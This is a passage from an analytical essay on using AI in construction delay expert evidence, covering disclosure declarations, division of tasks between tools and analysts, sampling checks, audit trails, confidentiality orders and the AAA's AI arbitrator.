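| Civil Justice Council, England and Wales | Recommendation, October 2026 | Experts in civil cases | AI that generated or influenced the substance of the report | The expert |
| New South Wales courts | Binding since February 2025 | Experts and the lawyers who instruct them | Planned use of generative AI, to get permission, and actual use, in the report | The expert |
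| US Federal Rule 702 | Binding | Parties who call experts | Nothing specific to AI | The party must prove reliability, and the expert must defend the opinion |
| Proposed US Federal Rule 707 | Stalled | Parties who offer AI output without an expert | Notice to the other side, in the redraft | The party offering the output |
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators | Guideline, binding only if adopted or ordered | Arbitrators, parties and their experts | Whatever the arbitrators order | Each person who uses AI |
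| RICS | Mandatory since March 2026 | Members and regulated firms | Planned use, to the client | The surveyor and the firm |

### Whether declarations are worth the trouble

A declaration of AI use helps the other side most when it identifies which material the AI produced. For example, a chronology might have 3,000 entries, including 300 that a model extracted from scanned letters and 2,700 that people entered. At five minutes per entry, checking them all would take 250 hours. If the declaration identifies the 300, the opposing expert can check those in 25 hours, starting with the few that concern the critical path.

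Disclosing only that "AI assisted in the preparation of this report" would save none of that time. It might not make readers more careful either, since general warnings about AI seem to have little effect. The Civil Justice Council is therefore right to ask for enough detail to test the evidence.

Another reason the Civil Justice Council gives for declarations is fairness between experts. If one expert uses AI to read the whole file without disclosing it and the other reads a sample by hand, the tribunal may give the first report more weight because it looks more thorough. If the tribunal knows how each expert worked, it can ask what checks the first expert made. A declaration may also discourage the worst uses of AI. An expert who had to describe his method would have found it hard to explain asking AI to show that 3M was "0% at fault".

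Opponents of requiring experts to declare AI use have a fair point about cost and delay. The interim report rejected declarations for lawyers' statements of case, warning that they could raise more questions for the court and add to delays. With expert reports, an advocate might spend an hour cross-examining an expert about using a model to shorten a paragraph, and only ten minutes on the disputed approval date. The group also expected it to become difficult to tell when and how someone had used AI, as software makers build it into ordinary legal tools. An expert may not know whether the search box in a document system uses a language model, and could accidentally make a false declaration.

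Fear of stigma may also discourage disclosure, because an expert who declares a harmless use may look less reliable than one who says nothing. No study of delay experts has measured this effect, and the judge in the *Cornwall* case was relaxed about such uses. But an expert deciding whether to mention a minor use will think about how opposing counsel could present it. Exempting administrative uses reduces the problem. So would a standard form that both experts have to complete, because a declaration by one would no longer look like an admission of fault.

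*Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI*, Legal Futures' account of the working group's progress in mid-2026, shows that the group considered whether existing safeguards, such as statements of truth and cross-examination, were enough. They probably are not enough for delay evidence, because an advocate has to know which date to challenge in cross-examination. The case for a declaration of AI use is strong when a tool has selected records, extracted facts or drafted findings, but weak when it has only tidied the language. The burden on the expert would depend mainly on whether they had kept a record of the tool's work from the start.

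## Which tasks can go to the tool and which stay with the analyst

The tasks the tool did determine what the expert has to record. No professional body has published a standard for dividing delay analysis between people and AI, so the most detailed proposals come from practitioners. Most of these practitioners work for firms that sell expert services, so they have a financial interest in keeping the expert in charge. None of them tested their proposed division of work on a real or invented dispute.

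### Hall's three groups of tasks

Hall sorts tasks by the knowledge they require. Some tasks, such as reading schedule files, extracting dates, drafting a chronology and computing float, need only the case record. AI can lead these tasks if the expert validates the output before it goes to the next stage.

Other tasks need professional knowledge from outside the record. They include choosing between possible baselines, selecting the method, telling real delay from deliberate use of float, and deciding who was responsible in unclear cases. AI can gather the material for these decisions, but the expert makes them. Defending the opinion is a separate category, because tribunals and opposing lawyers require a named person to do it.

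Within these groups, Hall would give the tool narrow tasks like those a senior analyst gives a junior, such as comparing two schedule updates and listing the activities that overran by more than a set amount. Hall writes that nobody experienced hands a junior a P6 file and asks who caused the delay.

Some tasks don't fit neatly into either group, because extracting even an approval date can require interpreting the contract as well as reading the record. In the sample project, the choice between day 30 and day 40 depends on whether the contract lets the factory start on a conditional approval. It is safer to ask the tool for every letter that approves, rejects or comments on the switchgear drawings, with its date and exact words. The expert can then decide which letter counts as the approval.

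### Where other practitioners draw the line

Patmore has AI extract and analyse data using a process the expert has set, but would also let it do more than Hall describes. The AI could compare a schedule with past projects to judge whether the planned durations were realistic, and identify common causes of delay from how often certain events occur.

The comparison with past projects could help an expert question a baseline that allowed the factory only 20 days. But counting events is a poor way to find causes, because the most frequent events may not be critical.

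At a London debate hosted by Ankura in 2025, experts were hesitant to use AI, according to Ankura's account on Mondaq. They feared criticism from tribunals, especially if AI formed the basis of their method or opinion. Participants were more positive about using AI to sort and filter documents at the start of a dispute, where they thought people could still check the output properly. In a poll at the event, 79 per cent had not yet come across an expert or legal team using AI in a formal dispute. That figure is more than a year old and excludes any use that respondents did not know about. Ankura sells models that search project records for evidence of delay, so it has an interest in presenting early sorting as the safe place to begin.

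Using AI to sort documents is easier to defend in cross-examination than using it to write an opinion, but it is not clearly safer. Later stages of the analysis depend on the sorting, and a letter the tool has left out is harder to notice than a bad argument.

Nikki-Ann Thomson, a chief risk officer writing for the claims organisation CLM, uses weather delays to show which tasks need an expert. A tool can read every schedule update and weather report and flag the days when the weather was unusual for the site. A scheduling expert then has to decide whether the weather delayed the critical path, or whether a subcontractor's inefficiency or a late design decision would have held up the work anyway.

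Decision makers may also use AI to review the parties' delay claims. White & Case's *Smart dispute boards* lists this among the uses that the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation's 2024 guidelines foresee for dispute boards. The first reader of an expert's report may therefore see it as an AI summary, which is a good reason to state the main findings and their limits plainly.

### A division of the work

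The table applies Hall's approach to nine tasks. It assigns the critical path calculation to scheduling software because language models are less reliable at it.

| Task | Who does it | What someone checks | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sorting | Classifier or language model | Samples of accepted and rejected documents, against a person's own reading | Instructions, labels and unreadable files |
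| Chronology | Language model drafts, analyst corrects | Critical dates against the original documents, and a sample of the rest | Source of each entry and every correction |
| Schedule parsing | Ordinary software, or AI if only a PDF exists | Activities, links and calendars against the native file or the print | File name, version and date |
| Critical path calculation | Scheduling software | Links against the real order of work, and results against actual progress | Settings and any changes to links |
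| Choice of method | Expert | The method against the contract and the available records | Reasons, and the methods rejected |
| Cause of delay | Expert, using records the tool gathered | Each suggested cause against both parties' records | Evidence for and against it |
| Concurrent delay | Expert on the facts, tribunal on the law | Start, end and effect of each delay, against the records and the schedule | The legal rule assumed, and results under other rules |
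| Drafting | Expert, with AI for factual passages | Every statement against the findings and their sources | AI drafts, prompts and changes |
| Testimony | Expert | The report against its sources, before the hearing | Corrections sent to the tribunal |

Hall expects clients to ask why the analysis is still expensive when AI does part of it. Five of the nine tasks stay mainly with the expert, and the other four need checks. A client should expect a smaller bill for assembling data, but not for deciding what caused the delay.

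### What lawyers and suppliers answer for

An expert cannot check a document that is missing from the file, so the instructing lawyers should be responsible for what they provide. They should say how they selected the documents, whether AI filtered them or wrote any of the summaries, and which court orders restrict the documents' use. They should leave the opinion to the expert.

Suppliers can answer for how their product works. Thomson advises buyers to require suppliers by contract to explain the model's method, disclose the limits of its training data and support an audit trail. A delay expert should also ask for test results on disputes outside the training data, and for notice before the supplier changes the model. Without that notice, one version might sort the first 20,000 letters and another the rest without the expert knowing, and checking the early letters would reveal little about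 the later ones.

General-purpose tools can also misunderstand construction terms. Rimkus' *Shaping the role of the Quantum Expert in Construction Disputes* (2025), by the quantum expert Damith Gayanga, warns that ChatGPT might read "time-related costs" as general inflation. In a claim, the phrase usually means the cost of staying on site longer. The supplier can disclose that it did not train the tool on construction contracts, but the expert has to notice the mistake and still owes a duty to the tribunal, whatever the supplier promises.

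Alvarez & Marsal warn that setting up a tool properly takes a lot of work, and that finding and fixing faults takes longer as the dataset grows. The expert has to answer for any errors in the witness box, even if the supplier is at fault. Alvarez & Marsal add that experts can lose their credibility or be removed from the case because of errors in the setup or output.

### Which entries to check

Checking everything the tool produces would cancel much of the time it saves. Suppose a language model extracts 4,000 dated entries from a large project's records. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about 333 hours. If 100 entries concern the critical path, an analyst could check those and a random sample of 300 others in about 33 hours.

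The analyst opens the original document for each of the 100 activities. The analyst should check the links between those activities just as carefully. Ordinary software can list the links that someone added or deleted between updates, and the analyst can then ask whether the work followed the order those links set.

A wrong date can also lead the analyst to overlook the path it belongs to. In the sample project, the misread approval makes path B end on day 80, while path A ends on day 88. An analyst who checks only the dates on path A will not open the approval letter. The check therefore has to include paths with little float. Path B appears to have eight days of float, so checking every path with less than 20 days would have caught the error. After each correction, the analyst recalculates the schedule and checks any activities that have become critical or nearly critical.

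For the other 3,900 entries, a random sample gives an upper limit on the error rate. If 1 per cent of them were wrong, the chance of finding no errors among 300 would be about 4.9 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding no errors in 300 therefore puts the error rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. When a sample has no errors, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of entries checked, so a limit of 0.5 per cent requires a sample of about 600. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and two raise it to about 2.1 per cent.

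A limit of 1 per cent still allows up to 39 wrong entries among the 3,900. If only one of them could change the result, a sample of 300 has a 92 per cent chance of missing it. The analyst therefore checks the critical dates individually instead of relying on the sample.

The calculation also assumes that the person checking notices every error in the sample. If they notice only half, a clean sample supports a limit of about 2 per cent, and if they notice a third, about 3 per cent. The sample also has to be random. Errors may be concentrated in handwritten diaries, so those deserve a separate sample.

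When the sample contains an error, the analyst should correct that entry and check for the same error elsewhere. For example, if the tool recorded a conditional approval as final, the analyst should look for every other conditional approval, because the tool may have misread them all.

A person should also check a sample of the documents that the tool rejected. Suppose the tool marks 36,000 of 40,000 documents as irrelevant and the person finds nothing relevant in a sample of 300. The error rate is probably below 1 per cent, but about 360 of the rejected documents could still be relevant. The analyst should therefore also read all correspondence about the disputed events, whatever label the tool gave it. In the sample project, that means every letter between the contractor and the engineer about the switchgear drawings.

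Gayanga points out that AI lets quantum experts examine a whole cost ledger, sometimes more than 100,000 entries, instead of a sample. That removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but the tool can still misread entries. With a 1 per cent error limit, up to 1,000 of 100,000 entries could be wrong, so the largest costs also need individual checks.

### What the audit trail contains

Thomson lists what to keep for AI-assisted work: the source data, the software and model version, the prompts, the human review process, and the metadata and logs. For the approval date in the sample project, an entry might look like this:

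| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Final approval of the switchgear drawings on day 40 |
| Sources | Engineer's letters of day 30 and day 40, with page numbers |
| Tool's answer | Day 30 |
| Tool and instruction | Model, version, date of use and full prompt |
| Check | Analyst's name and the date they read both letters |
| Correction | Day 40, because the first approval was conditional and did not let the factory start |
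| Where used | Critical path calculation and the relevant paragraph of the report |

The tool's wrong answer belongs in the record, because deleting it would hide a type of error that might occur elsewhere. The expert should also keep the output itself, because the supplier may withdraw the model before the hearing.

An output can be traceable without being good evidence. Barakat's article for ABA Construction Forum Division 1 gives the example of a tool that supports its warning with counts of phrases in the contractor's emails, including 23 uses of "critical path" in less than three weeks. Anyone can verify that count, but a contractor might use the phrase often because its own work was late. The audit trail therefore has to include the expert's reasoning as well as the tool's output.

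### When confidentiality orders limit the tools

Hall notes that delay analysis often involves whole case files under protective orders, which are court orders that limit who may see the documents. Uploading these files to an AI supplier may count as giving them to a third party.

Gayanga warns that using ChatGPT or Copilot without a business agreement could send project data to another country and breach confidentiality clauses or privacy laws. A business agreement can restrict where the supplier stores the data, who may read it and whether the supplier uses it for training. But an agreement between the supplier and the expert's firm cannot override a court order that names the people who may see the documents.

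Before uploading anything, the expert should ask the instructing lawyers what the order allows. If it does not allow the tool, the lawyers can ask the other party or the court for permission. The expert could also run a model on the firm's own computers, but would have to test it separately, because test results from a supplier's larger model would not apply. Removing names from the documents is a weaker solution, because drawings and prices can still be confidential and the analyst needs to know who wrote each letter.

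An order may also require everyone to destroy the documents when the case ends. Prompts and extracted text can contain passages from protected letters, so the audit trail may fall under the same requirement. The lawyers should agree at the start how long the expert can keep the audit trail and who may see it. Otherwise the expert might have to choose between breaching the order and losing the record that supports the report.

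### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association, a large not-for-profit provider of arbitration, has given AI a bigger role than most of these experts would. Its AI arbitrator drafts the decision. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the launch on 3 November 2025, for disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. The Association trained the system on its own construction awards, more than 1,500 of them according to Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators*, and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. Both parties must agree to use it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, commercial disputes can now use it too, and a case goes through these steps:

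| Stage | What the AI does | What the parties do | What the human arbitrator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities | Confirm or correct the summaries | |
| Case summary | Writes a timeline and sets out the positions and issues | Comment on them | Reviews the summaries and comments |
| Analysis | Summarises and analyses the main issues | Do not see the analysis | Edits the summaries and comments on the analysis |
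| Award | Drafts a decision with reasons | See only the final award | Approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs |

Letting the parties correct the timeline is a strong safeguard. In the sample project, a contractor that read "drawings approved, day 30" would object at once, because it knows what happened and has $200,000 at stake. But the parties do not see how the AI uses the timeline to assign responsibility. If the dates are right but the AI still attributes the whole delay to the contractor's steelwork, only the human arbitrator can catch the mistake. After the award, the arbitrator can correct clerical, typographical and calculation errors but cannot change the decision.

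The American Arbitration Association stresses on its website that a human always decides the outcome. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which the human reviews and finalises. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the human starts with a proposed answer, and people tend to rely less on a computer when they form their own view first. KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) also warns that arbitrators may rely too much on the AI's analysis. Under the rules, the AI also selects the human who will review its draft, although the Association replaces that person if a party objects.

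The short deadline and limited fee may add to the problem. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. A claim costs $2,500, which covers both the Association's fees and the arbitrator's pay. At an assumed $500 an hour, the whole amount would buy five hours of the arbitrator's time. That may be enough to review an unpaid invoice with ten exhibits, but not a schedule with 3,000 activities.

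Akin's *International Arbitration* described the service in early 2026 as limited to low-value cases without live witnesses or complex issues of fact or law, so it was not built for large delay claims. A party could submit a delay expert's report as evidence, but nobody would cross-examine the expert. A dispute about concurrent delay would usually need a different procedure.

The American Arbitration Association has published figures for its system's speed and cost, but not for its accuracy. Its website describes savings of 20 to 25 per cent in time and at least 35 per cent in cost as "early results". However, a leaflet from the Association (2025) advertised the same cost saving on 8 October 2025, before the system launched, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued an award as of March 2026. The figures therefore began as estimates, and the website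 gives no number of completed cases to show that they are now based on actual results.

The time savings are also hard to reconcile. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the Association said cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a saving of 40 to 50 per cent, which is twice the figure on the website. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, the filing periods and the five days for the award add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, even without the feedback stage. A 30-day case would need both parties to file early.

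The most useful missing information is how often the human arbitrator changes the draft, and in what way. That would be hard to interpret alone, since arbitrators might approve, say, 95 per cent of drafts either because the drafts are good or because they read them too quickly. A better test would give the same cases to arbitrators who had not seen the drafts and compare the results.

It is also unclear how courts will treat these awards. Bloomberg Government reported in February 2026 that California had moved closer to banning arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. An arbitrator's signature may not protect an award, since the Quebec court set aside one that a human arbitrator had issued. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without obvious signs such as invented cases. The Association could help by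 recording the arbitrator's changes, though parties would need access to that record.

The American Arbitration Association also offers the Resolution Simulator, which predicts an outcome from one party's documents. The Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026) presents the simulator as a planning tool with no binding result. In the sample project, a contractor that uploaded only its own letters could get a confident prediction that it would win, because the simulator would not have the engineer's rejection of the drawings. The prediction would be more useful for planning if the contractor also uploaded the other side's strongest documents.

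### Accuracy and responsibility

Hall believes that a named person will have to answer for the opinion "regardless of how capable AI becomes". This is partly right, because accuracy and responsibility differ. Suppose future tests showed that a model identified the cause of delay correctly in 95 cases out of 100 and experts in 85. A tribunal that wanted the fewest mistakes would have good reason to prefer the model. But a contractor that lost because of one of the model's five errors would still want someone to explain the finding, correct it and face consequences for carelessness, and the model's higher accuracy would not provide that.

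Barakat argues that a system that is 99 per cent accurate but cannot explain itself is worthless in an important dispute. That is too strong for tasks whose answer people can look up. If the model finds the letter from day 40, it hardly matters how, because anyone can read the letter. The argument is much stronger for concurrent delay, where no document contains the answer and the tribunal has to judge the reasoning. Barakat admits that human experts are biased too, but says that a lawyer can question them about their careers and assumptions.

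A person can also be responsible for a decision without being liable for it. The Association says that its human arbitrator remains responsible for the award, but under its rules neither the arbitrator nor the Association can be held liable for anything connected with the case. The parties also may not call the arbitrator to testify about it. The arbitrator can be removed for bias, and a court may set the award aside, but the losing party cannot recover its money from the arbitrator.

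An expert's signature has a similar weakness if the expert had no real chance to check the work. If an expert signs a report based on 40,000 documents, most of which only a tool has processed, the tribunal can hold the expert responsible, but the findings aren't necessarily more accurate. A named expert is worth having when they have the time and records to check the tool's findings and the authority to overrule them.

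Hall's claim is weakest as a prediction about what tribunals will always require, because parties and lawmakers can change the procedure. The stalled US proposal on machine-generated evidence would have set a standard for AI output offered without an expert, and businesses could agree to accept a calculated extension of time for small claims. A supporter writing in the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* objects to the claim that AI will "never" resolve disputes, because it is improving so quickly. That is a fair reply to doubts about accuracy, but it leaves open who would be responsible for the remaining mistakes.

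The Australian judge Michael Lee doubts that the traditional expert witness will survive the next decade. He told an expert witness symposium in Sydney that the rising cost of litigation keeps ordinary people and small businesses from obtaining justice, and that expert evidence contributes significantly to that cost (Taylor, 2026, *‘An endangered species’*). He also questioned why courts often identify problems with expert evidence only after the parties have paid for expensive reports.

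Unlike Hall and Patmore, Justice Lee does not sell expert services, but his keynote speech is not evidence that AI can do the work. His argument about cost is still convincing. If each side in the $200,000 dispute paid a delay expert $50,000, the experts would cost half the amount at stake. Many contractors would give up the claim or settle for less, however good the evidence was.

His prediction and Hall's could both come true. The parties might share one expert, who uses AI to assemble the dates and asks both sides to correct them before writing anything. If the parties agreed on everything except whether the day 30 approval was final, the expert could report on that question alone. The parties would no longer hire competing experts, but a named person would still have to explain why the date was day 40.
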